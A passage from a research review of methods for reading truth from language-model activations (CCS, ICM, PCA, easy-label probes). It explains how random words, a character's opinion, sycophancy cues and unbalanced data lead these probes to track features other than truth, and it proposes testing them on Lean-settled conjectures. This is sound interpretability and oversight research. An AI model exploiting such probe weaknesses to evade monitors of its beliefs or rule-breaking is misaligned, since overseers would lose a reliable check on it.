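Shrivastava and colleagues had trouble reproducing ICM, although they used the published code and confirmed the settings with its creators. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished. On the gender task, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. A researcher would need correct labels to know when to stop the search at its peak accuracy.

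They also found two problems with the original figures. The first is that the prompts ended in an unnecessary space, which may have lowered the accuracy of the baselines. Removing it raised accuracy slightly when the model had no examples, and more when it had examples with random labels. The second problem is that asking the model about the authors' gender gave about 75% in their runs, not the 65% originally reported, and correct labels raised that to only 78%. They are not sure why their figure was higher, but differences in prompt format may be part of the reason. If their figure is right, asking the model directly is enough to get most of its advantage over people on this task.

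The other problem is that the check for contradictions uses the correct labels on TruthfulQA. It requires all answers with the same correct label to receive the same predicted label. For example, London, Rome and Moscow are all listed as wrong answers to a question about the biggest European city that does not host a national government. If the model confidently labels London wrong, the check marks Rome and Moscow wrong too, even if the model's own predictions for them were uncertain. ICM's 90.9% on TruthfulQA is therefore not fully label-free, and it is weaker evidence than it seemed that ICM avoids common misconceptions.

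Similar results hold for probes. In a discussion of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, a commenter described a probe that searches for labels that are consistent and that another probe can predict well from the rest of the data. Trained on 100 unlabelled examples, it recovered about 100% of the gap on most of the usual truth datasets. Shrivastava and colleagues then found that CCS does about as well as this probe, and that both often come close to a supervised probe. They think this is because both methods look for a direction that splits the data with a wide margin. CCS therefore works much better on clean sets of simple statements than its results on TruthfulQA and Alpaca suggest.

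### More training data favours correct labels

On the standard tasks, ICM and the simpler methods had about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on about 30,000 examples of mathematics and chat replies, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly ten more points. Most of the label-free methods did not improve, and some fell to between 50% and 55%. The researchers did not test ICM on this many examples.

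They explain this by distinguishing between eliciting an ability and teaching one. A small training set mainly indicates which of the model's existing abilities to use, and the model can often identify these without the labels. A large set of correct labels also adds information the model lacked. This agrees with the theory of Qiu and colleagues, in which the useful signal in methods like ICM comes from pretraining. Searching for coherent labels can organize what the model has already learned, but it cannot add new facts.

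Large training sets are less of an advantage for truth probes, because a probe is supposed to measure what the model already represents, and a method that teaches the model new answers no longer does that. For this purpose, a label-free method may only need to be as accurate as one trained on a small set of correct labels. Correct labels are still better for getting the most accurate answers, wherever people can supply thousands of them.

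### Equal accuracy on questions people can answer

Equal accuracy shows that a model can contain a usable concept of a correct answer, and that researchers can sometimes find it without labels. That was far from obvious before CCS. It also shows that label-free methods are worth trying when labels are expensive or poor, as they were on the gender task.

High accuracy on a benchmark does not show that a label-free method finds the truth where people are wrong. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and common belief is right on 980 of them. A method that tracks common belief perfectly scores 98%, while one that tracks truth but makes random errors on 3% of the questions scores 97%. The belief tracker scores higher, although it is wrong on all 20 questions where common belief is wrong. Supervised probes have the same problem, so near-equal scores do not favour either kind of method on questions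 beyond human knowledge.

Shrivastava and colleagues similarly see no strong reason to expect simple techniques like theirs to reveal superhuman knowledge, since the techniques may fail where some human beliefs are wrong but consistent and prominent in the model. Their datasets also suited the techniques in other ways, because the answers were balanced and no feature was more prominent than the truth.

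Burns and colleagues and the ICM team compared their methods with training on labels for the same kind of question as the test, not on labels for easier questions. In a direct test by Mallen and colleagues, training on easy labels beat CCS, while Canavan and colleagues got mixed results that depended on model size. One participant in a discussion of the work by Shrivastava and colleagues wrote that training on easy labels does not work very well in practice if the easy and hard data differ enough. None of these studies compared ICM with a model trained only on easy labels. ICM was about as accurate as training on labels for the test's kind of question, but we don't know whether it would beat training on the easy labels that people could actually provide.

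## Whether methods without labels find truth or some other feature

Training a probe without human labels keeps out the labellers' mistakes, but also removes the labels' guidance about which feature to find. In several experiments, label-free methods found a feature other than truth. Probes trained on easy labels sometimes did the same.

### Other features that satisfy the CCS loss

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent under negation. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that a great many others can satisfy the CCS loss. Take any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions an animal. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose a probe outputs p+ = h for the "Yes" text and p− = 1 − h for the "No" text. Its losses are

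consistency loss = (h − (1 − (1 − h)))² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0

The confidence loss is zero because one of h and 1 − h is always 0. The probe's final answer is ½(h + (1 − (1 − h))) = h, so it answers "Yes" to both "Are cats mammals?" and "Are cats reptiles?" while achieving the lowest possible loss.

A second proof shows that any probe, even an imperfect one, can have its answers to chosen questions reversed without changing its loss. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p reverses an answer. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency loss is 0.01 before and after. The original confidence loss would change, because it is low only when one of the probabilities is near 0. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected version that treats probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, so it stays at 0.1² = 0.01. For any set of answers, then, some probe gives those answers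 with the same loss as the starting probe.

The proofs do not show that a linear probe can follow every such property, because the activations may contain no suitable direction. Normalization also limits which properties a probe can follow. It gives the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts the same average activation, so a linear probe must give both groups the same average score. A probe with equally strong scores for every question can do that only if about half the questions have the property. Many properties still meet this condition, and only experiments can show which one a method finds.

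### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues ran their main experiments on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one experiment, the contrast pairs described a film review as "positive" or "negative". They added "Banana" to the end of both texts in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" to the end of both texts in the rest.

CCS, PCA and k-means clustering, which groups points by distance, classified the reviews well without the extra words. With them, accuracy fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means now sorted the reviews by their final word, and so did many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights. Keeping the probe with the lowest loss, as Burns and colleagues did, may not help, because a probe that tracks the word can have an equally low loss. When the task was to identify a text's topic, which was more prominent than the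 extra word, PCA and k-means still found the right answer.

A more realistic experiment used an opinion as the distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whom everyone agrees with, and said whether she thought the review was positive or negative. The researchers chose this opinion at random. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but did poorly at predicting whether the review was actually positive or negative. T5-FLAN-XXL, a model with extra training in following instructions, was less affected, so the researchers repeated her opinion in the prompt to get a similar effect.

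Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected whether the last word of the text matched the word in Alice's opinion, which is a simpler explanation than a feature for what Alice believes. The experiment shows that an opinion in the prompt can lead a label-free method to find a feature other than truth, but it is weaker evidence that such methods find representations of belief.

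In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her opinion of the text being classified. Nearly half of the CCS probes still gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies, while PCA and k-means remained accurate.

Logistic regression trained on correct labels worked well throughout, so the right answers were still readable from the activations. But those labels came from the same distorted data, and the researchers reported the regression's accuracy on its training examples, so the result does not show that labels on easier statements would have been enough.

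### How a probe detects a word that both halves share

The "Banana" result is puzzling at first. Both texts in a pair end with the same word, so a feature for "Banana" has the same value in both, and a probe that used it would fail the consistency requirement. The probe must be using a combination of two features:

| End of the text | Combined feature |
|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 |
| negative. Banana | 0 |
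| positive. Shed | 0 |
| negative. Shed | 1 |

This combination takes opposite values on the two halves of every pair, and the probe's final answer is "positive" for every review followed by "Banana". It is a form of exclusive or (XOR), which depends on whether two features match. Normalization doesn't remove it, because it equals 1 for half of the "positive" texts and half of the "negative" texts.

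*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (Marks, 2024) reports that language models do represent such useless combinations, which Marks had doubted and set out to disprove. He put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of plain and negated statements about cities and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2-13B. Linear probes could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. When Marks centred the plain and negated statements separately, much as CCS does with its two halves, probes could no longer detect "not" but could still detect the combination. A commenter who ran a similar test on another model reached at most 75%, so some models may represent these combinations less clearly.

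The same combinations could mislead supervised probes. If every training statement begins with "Alice:", the labels fit the combination of truth and "Alice" as well as they fit truth. If both varied equally, a probe would learn an even mixture of the two and do no better than chance on statements beginning with "Bob:". In Marks's test, a probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, which suggests that the combinations usually vary less than the basic features. Label-free methods are more vulnerable because their normalization removes the strongest difference between the two halves of each contrast pair but leaves the combinations. Researchers can't remove all the combinations as well, because truth is itself one of them in these pairs. It combines whether the review is positive with whether the text ends in "positive".

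### The contribution of contrast pairs

Farquhar and colleagues cite Scott Emmons's argument that contrast pairs account for most of CCS's success. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, simpler methods applied to the differences between the two halves of each pair reached 97% to 98% of CCS's accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than two independent methods with those accuracies would, which they took as a sign that the consistency loss adds little.

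However, PCA on contrast pairs also takes consistency into account. It favours directions along which the scores of the two halves vary a lot and move in opposite directions. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the high variance corresponds to confidence and the opposite movement to consistency. So PCA and CCS reward similar things, and both favour whichever feature differs most between the halves.

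*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reaches a related conclusion by removing the terms of the CCS loss one at a time. It argues for a relative definition of consistency, which turns the search into a linear algebra problem. Emmons's argument therefore holds in a modified form. Consistency matters, but most of it is already present in the variation between contrast pairs, so a more elaborate loss function probably won't make a method much better at identifying truth.

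### When belief varies more than truth

In the two-coordinate example, PCA gave a true but disbelieved statement a score of 0 when truth and belief varied equally. Making belief more salient lowers that score. If b is +2 or −2 while t is still +1 or −1, and people are wrong about 10% of the statements, the variances of t and b are 1 and 4, and their covariance is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6. The first principal component is then about (0.40, 0.92), and the statement scores 0.40 − 2 × 0.92 = −1.44, so the probe classifies it as false, as people believe it to be.

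The table compares this with supervised probes in the same model. Every label is correct, and each direction has length one.

| Probe | Training statements | Direction | Score if true but disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 10% disputed, unlabelled | (0.40, 0.92) | −1.44 |
| Difference in means | 10% disputed, labelled | (0.53, 0.85) | −1.17 |
| Logistic regression | 10% disputed, labelled | (1, 0) | +1 |
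| Difference in means or logistic regression | None disputed, labelled | (0.45, 0.89) | −1.34 |

PCA classifies 90% of all statements correctly but gets every disputed one wrong. A probe trained on easy labels makes the same errors because its training data contains no disputed statements. Adding correct labels for disputed statements can solve the problem, depending on the method. Logistic regression finds the direction that separates the labels, but the difference in means still tracks belief.

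CCS is harder to analyse because a large enough weight on either coordinate brings its loss close to zero. But belief needs only half as much weight to produce equally confident predictions, so training will tend to move towards belief first.

### Cluster normalization

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues propose removing distracting features before the search begins. Their method, cluster normalization, averages the two activations in each contrast pair and groups pairs with similar averages. It then normalizes the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each group. If one group contains all the pairs ending in "Banana", the combined feature in that group depends only on whether the text says "positive" or "negative", and normalization removes it. Truth should remain, because each pair contains one true text and one false one, and averaging them keeps that difference from affecting the grouping.

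When random words were added to film reviews, the method raised CCS's accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%. Logistic regression trained on correct labels reached 94%. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, the method raised CCS's accuracy from 56% to 77%, but PCA's only from 68% to 69%.

Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. Most of their CCS probes on Mistral-7B did not follow Alice's stated opinion. In a version of the experiment with the anti-capitalist Alice, CCS stayed accurate on all three models they tested, with or without cluster normalization. How easily an opinion distracts a probe therefore depends a lot on the model.

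Cluster normalization did not reduce sensitivity to prompt wording. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims, many of them based on common misconceptions. PCA was 66% accurate with a plain prompt and 79% accurate when the prompt also told the model to read each claim literally and avoid common myths. Logistic regression trained on correct labels was 81% accurate with either prompt. The activations therefore contained about the same information under both prompts, but PCA recovered much less of it under the plain one. Someone without labels would not know which prompt to prefer.

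The method also can't distinguish what the model knows from what a simulated character would know, as its inventors acknowledge. Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when they tried it on mathematics problems with a professor's opinion in the prompt.

### Distracting features in more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues provide the most useful comparison because they tested label-free methods, a probe trained on easy labels, and mixtures of the two on the same data. The label-free methods included CCS, PCA and bootstrapped prompting, and the easy-label probe was trained on number comparisons. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the tests of distracting features.

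The first dataset paired a correct and an incorrect solution to each school mathematics problem, and each method had to say which was right. The researchers then added one of three distractions to the prompt, unrelated to which solution was correct:

- a sycophancy cue, saying that a professor had given a particular answer
- extra punctuation in one solution
- a change of tense in one solution

The sycophancy cue lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation changed most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and a change of tense by no more than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's answer is the most salient of the three changes. The cue may also have changed the model's own judgement of the solutions, since a professor's answer is normally good evidence. A perfect probe would then have detected the changed judgement, which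 could account for some of the drop.

The other datasets already contained a competing feature. LIAR is a collection of political statements labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which are unrelated in the version used here. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method mostly followed political leaning, as it should. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method still agreed more with the political labels than with the accuracy labels. The only exceptions were ensembles of principal components, which add up the scores of many directions.

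Civil Comments contains comments from news sites, labelled for several kinds of incivility. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting agreed with the toxicity labels about as much as with the explicitness labels, or more. Bootstrapped prompting had failed on LIAR, where only one other method avoided the distracting feature. A researcher would therefore need labels from the real task to know which of the two methods to trust.

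These results count against easy labels as much as against label-free methods. The number probe was not trained on any political statements, so it could not have learned political leaning from its training data. One possible explanation is that the probe's direction overlaps slightly with the one for political leaning. Suppose the probe puts a weight of 1 on truth and 0.2 on political leaning, which does no harm when the statements are about numbers. If truth is ±1 in the political statements but leaning is ±6, leaning contributes ±1.2 to the score and outweighs truth. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model may lack the information needed to judge many politicians' claims, and a probe can't recover information that isn't in the model.

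### Unbalanced training data

Researchers who look for rare events, such as an AI system breaking rules, will have training data in which nearly all the answers are the same. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains why this is a problem for methods that normalize contrast pairs. Suppose a true text has a truth value of +1 and a false one −1, and the correct answer to 90% of the questions is "Yes". The "Yes" texts then average 0.8 and the "No" texts −0.8, and normalization subtracts these averages along with the effect of the words "Yes" and "No".

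| Share of questions with answer "Yes" | Difference between halves if "Yes" | Difference if "No" | Variance due to truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

At 90%, the difference still has the right sign for every question, but a little noise can reverse that sign for most of them. Truth also accounts for much less variation, so another feature can more easily become the most salient one. On film reviews, CCS's accuracy fell considerably once the split reached 20 to 80. On RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the drop came at 10 to 90.

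Canavan and colleagues' results on mathematics only partly fit this explanation. As expected, CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct. But when all of them were incorrect, both probes did about as well as with balanced data, or better, although normalization should have removed truth there too. Real activations don't take just two values, so some errors may register more strongly than others, and that variation would survive normalization. The researchers did not test this possibility.

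On malicious computer commands, most methods did poorly even with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to distracting features such as length. The methods' scores often fell further when the data were unbalanced. Imbalance could not harm the number probe, which reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model.

The 0.87 result is good evidence that easy labels can help where label-free training performs worst, but it comes from a single, flawed dataset. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and none in the malicious ones, so a probe might have gained some accuracy by reacting to the style of the commands.

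### Questions without a definite answer

In Canavan and colleagues' test with mathematics solutions and political value judgements, a good probe would have scored the political claims in the middle of its range. The researchers measured

relative confidence = ½Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores)

with equal weight on the two kinds of question. If all the political claims score exactly in the middle, this comes to 1. If their scores are spread out just like the mathematics scores, it is 0.5. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the label-free, easy-label or combined methods reached a relative confidence of 0.6. Even if the two kinds of question had the same average score, a value below 0.6 means that the political scores varied more than two-thirds as much as the mathematics scores. CCS was one of the methods that mainly separated mathematics from politics.

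A supervised probe did much better when the researchers trained it on correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for the political claims. The activations therefore contained enough information to distinguish the two kinds of question. People can often recognize a value judgement even if they can't settle it, so labels of this kind would be fairly easy to collect. Recognizing a factual question that is beyond the model's knowledge would be harder. The number probe could not have learned to be uncertain, because every comparison in its training data had a definite answer.

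### Combined methods and ensembles

Canavan and colleagues trained probes on the CCS loss and the number labels together, and used those labels to weight ensembles of directions. They also built ensembles with a vote that needs no labels. They added each new direction unchanged if it agreed with the existing members on more than half of the examples, and reversed its sign before adding it if it didn't.

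The combinations beat other methods on some tests, but not reliably on any of the three problems. The ensembles of principal components resisted political leaning but not toxicity, and none of the combined methods solved overconfidence. On malicious commands, with the 70B model and unbalanced training data, the combined methods scored 0.75 or lower, while the number labels alone scored 0.87. Adding a label-free signal from badly unbalanced data can therefore make a probe worse.

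These results don't rule out better combinations. Canavan and colleagues took their easy labels from one narrow subject, although they saw similar performance in early tests with more of Marks and Tegmark's datasets. They did not try labels on easy political statements or easy commands, and they did not test methods that retrain the whole model.

### Failures that easy labels prevent

Unbalanced data harms only label-free methods and combinations that include them, because the harm comes from normalizing and searching the unlabelled data. Training a probe on easy labels avoids this problem and also establishes which end of the probe's direction means "true". Of these methods, only CCS depends on its random starting weights, since PCA has no random start and logistic regression normally reaches the same solution from any starting point. Labels on the target data also protected probes against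 random words and changes in the prompt, but none of these studies tested whether easy labels give the same protection.

Overconfidence and distraction by salient features affect both supervised probes and label-free methods. A supervised probe can also learn the wrong feature when its labels fit two features equally well, as in Jayabahu's game of allies and rivals. Changing only the step and batch sizes used to train one model raised such probes' AUROC for the true value in rival conversations from 0.056 to 0.815.

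Better consistency tests might exclude features that track random words, but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would exclude features that track other people's beliefs. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe can help a model predict text from the internet, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Labels on easy questions do little to exclude them, because supporters of opposing parties give the same answers to those questions.

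## How either method could be tested beyond human knowledge

Suppose two probes disagree about whether a new compound would dissolve in water. A probe trained on easy labels scores the claim as true, and a label-free probe scores it as false. Nobody can tell which probe is wrong until someone makes the compound and tests it. The case for label-free methods depends on questions like this, but almost every experiment so far has used questions with known answers.

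Without correct answers, nobody can show that a supervised probe still tracks truth beyond human knowledge, or that a label-free probe does so better. Success with human-level models, which Burns argues is evidence about superhuman ones, is indirect evidence at best. Failures are also hard to notice, because a probe that has stopped tracking truth still gives every statement a score. Canavan and colleagues warn that good results even on their own harder datasets may not carry over to real tasks, which may pose unforeseen problems.

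### Questions whose answers someone already knows

Researchers usually test on questions with known answers instead, hiding the answers from the method and using them only for scoring. Canavan and colleagues also kept their methods from using the share of correct answers in the training data, or any information about which distracting features it contained. But the model being probed may still have read the answers during its own training. The true answers to such questions also rarely differ from what people believe, so the results rarely show whether a method detects truth or human belief.

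Another substitute, called sandwiching, uses a model whose knowledge of a subject falls between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts supply the labels, and the experts only score the results. For example, people with no medical training could label the medical statements they feel sure about, and doctors could check how a probe classifies the rest. Mallen and colleagues credit the approach to a 2022 paper by Bowman and colleagues.

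Sandwiching tests whether a method can outdo its labellers, using labels that can contain mistakes real people make. It can't test whether the method outdoes the experts who score it. A probe that tracks medical opinion would pass, and doctors can't reliably score a model that knows more than they do.

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposes a way to test models without knowing the answers. Researchers look for related questions whose correct answers must fit together in a way that people can verify. For example, an event cannot be less likely to happen by December than by June, so a model that gives December the lower probability has made a mistake somewhere. Such checks can expose some silent failures, but a probe for human belief can pass them, just as it can pass checks on negation. They also do not compare the two kinds of probe evenly, because CCS trains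 on consistency and most supervised probes do not.

### Answers that arrive later

Researchers can also use questions that events or experiments settle after a model's training. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on a news-forecasting language model to predict whether its forecasts would turn out to be right, using the actual outcomes as labels. One probe had almost the same AUROC as the model's stated confidence (0.756 and 0.758), but its probabilities matched the actual success rate more closely. The study did not include a label-free probe. Some questions were also easier because news articles in the prompt mentioned the answer. The model was right at least 86% of the time on those questions, and at most 33% of the time when no article mentioned the answer.

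Experiments can supply labels in the same way. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected 405 questions about the results of physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025, later than the models' training data. The models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. The experts could tell which results they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. Their activations might still distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones better than their stated confidence does, but these results give little reason to expect it. Building the dataset cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of expert time.

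In some fields, labels from experiments can train a system to make better judgements than the people who would otherwise have supplied the labels. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system trained on 6,000 pairs of AI research ideas with known experimental results to predict which idea in a pair would work better. On newer pairs about language processing, it was right 64.4% of the time, well ahead of human experts.

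A question that nobody can answer yet may still be within human ability. Nobody knows the result of next year's election because the vote hasn't happened, and a model may predict it no better than a pollster. Published experiments can also be wrong.

### Conjectures that a computer has settled

Mathematics has a more reliable check. Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people write mathematical statements and proofs in a formal language. Its kernel checks every step of a proof. A conjecture is true as written if the kernel accepts a proof of it, and false if the kernel accepts a proof of its negation, whether or not anyone has understood the proof. Until then, nobody could have labelled the conjecture with confidence.

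In 2026, AI systems began to produce such proofs in large numbers. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) gave language models 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, with a $50 budget per attempt. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of them. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) chose 68 harder conjectures from the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. Over repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra proved three and disproved two. More proofs will follow. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection that includes 1,642 open conjectures already written in Lean, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) introduces a weekly collection of new conjectures from recent mathematics papers.

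Disproved conjectures are especially useful for testing truth probes, because mathematicians often expected them to be true. Erdős and two co-authors asked about infinite networks in which every finite part becomes two-colourable after removing very few links. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly the number of removals allowed grew with the size of the part. GPT-6 Astra proved that if the number grows slowly enough, three colours always suffice. The Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim in algebra, also turned out to be false in three dimensions, and a Lean proof confirmed this using a statement already in the public collection. Experts could not have supplied these labels from their own opinions, and a probe that tracks what mathematicians expect would probably get both conjectures wrong.

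### A test for both kinds of probe

Researchers could use these statements to compare the two kinds of probe directly:

1. Choose a model with public weights whose training data ends before anyone settled the conjectures, and do not train it further.
2. Train a supervised probe on easy mathematics, such as arithmetic and textbook results, including negated statements.
3. Train a label-free probe on the conjectures, pairing each with its negation. Use only the easy labels to choose the layer, prompt and sign for both probes.
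4. Freeze both probes and publish their scores for every conjecture and its negation.
5. Once Lean has accepted a proof or disproof, check whether each probe gave the true half of the pair the higher score.

Researchers could start with conjectures that AI systems have already settled, as long as the model's training data predates the results. Publishing scores for conjectures that are still open would be more convincing, because nobody could adjust a probe to fit the answers.

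If most of the conjectures turn out to be true, a probe could do well by always preferring the conjecture to its negation. Researchers should therefore report results for proved and disproved conjectures separately. They would also need a comparison probe, trained on some of the settled conjectures and tested on the rest.

| Easy-label probe | Label-free probe | Comparison probe | What would follow |
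|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Good | Easy labels are enough for these questions |
| Near chance | Good | Good | The label-free method finds answers that easy labels miss |
| Good | Near chance | Good | Easy labels work where the label-free method fails |
| Near chance | Near chance | Good | The answers are there, but neither method finds them |
| Near chance | Near chance | Near chance | Little about either method, since the model may not represent the answers |

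A useful test would need hundreds of settled conjectures. Suppose the two probes disagree on 40 of 147 conjectures, and the label-free probe is right on 26 of those. Its accuracy is 8 percentage points higher, but two equally good probes would differ by at least that much by chance about 8% of the time.

No study appears to have run this test by early December 2026. The closest work on open mathematics used no probe. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis and estimate its chance of settling each one. The researchers removed unsuitable entries, leaving 87. The model's estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine. Its estimates still tended to be higher for the conjectures it later settled (AUROC 0.714). A model can therefore have some useful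 information about an open problem before solving it. But the model was estimating whether it could settle each conjecture, and it may have had no information about whether the conjecture was true.

### Limits of a test in mathematics

A model may not represent the answer to a conjecture until it has worked it out. GPT-6 Astra took between 5 and 84 hours for each successful attempt on the Erdős conjectures, whereas a truth probe normally uses activations from a single reading of the statement. Probes lose accuracy even on statements that take only a few steps to check. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which a probe could partly predict whether a model would answer a trivia question correctly before it began to answer, but was less successful on mathematical questions.

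Probes do better once the model has done some reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested probes on competition mathematics, reading the activations just before the model gave its final answer. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.93 on two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. Researchers could let a model reason about a conjecture before they probe its activations. If the model finds a proof, though, Lean can check it and nobody needs the probe. The test would be most informative when the model has found good reasons to believe or doubt a conjecture but can't yet prove or disprove it.

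Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Khaitan and colleagues excluded two of the model's answers because they relied on conditions having been left out of the researchers' versions of the problems. An audit of 100 other statements in *Formal Conjectures* found at least 14 that did not match their sources. If a probe is applied to a conjecture in English but the label comes from a faulty Lean version, the label may be wrong. People still have to compare the two versions, but this requires judging what a statement means, not whether it is true.

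An open conjecture may also be less difficult than it sounds. For 47% of the conjectures that Adamczewski used, the encyclopedia entry for the sequence lists no links or references, so perhaps nobody had tried very hard to settle them. A competent mathematician might have settled some of them in a week. The Erdős conjectures are better examples of questions that people have tried and failed to answer, but five settled cases are too few to compare two probes. Some supposedly open problems also have published solutions, which might be in a model's training data. Six of the 100 conjectures on ChatGPT's list had already been solved in print, and five of those six were listed as open.

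Even a clear result in mathematics might not apply to other subjects. Azizian and colleagues found that probes did not transfer between mathematics and general knowledge, and mathematical statements follow from axioms, unlike claims about medicine or politics. Most people also have no opinion about an obscure conjecture, so a model may only weakly represent what humans believe about it. A label-free probe that finds truth in mathematics could still pick up political leaning instead when applied to a politician's claims.

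### Labels that no person has judged

If a proof checker can supply labels for testing, it can also supply them for training. In Adamczewski's experiment, the conjectures that Claude Opus 4.8 settled cost an average of about $10 each. Even if every failed attempt used its full $50, the 147 labels cost less than $19,000. Researchers could train a supervised probe on some of these labels, so that it learned from questions that people had not been able to answer.

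Simpler checkers can do the same for other kinds of reasoning. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can read from a model's activations which statements follow from a set of premises. A logic program, not a person, determines the correct answers.

Labels can come from sources other than human judgment, which weakens the premise that they are limited to what people already know. A supervised probe could learn from proofs, experiments and the outcomes of forecasts without inheriting human beliefs about those questions. But this works only when the answer can be checked. A proof checker cannot determine whether a complicated plan has a hidden flaw, and running the plan to find out might cause the harm that the probe was meant to prevent. In such cases, a supervised probe would still have to generalize from questions whose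 answers can be checked.
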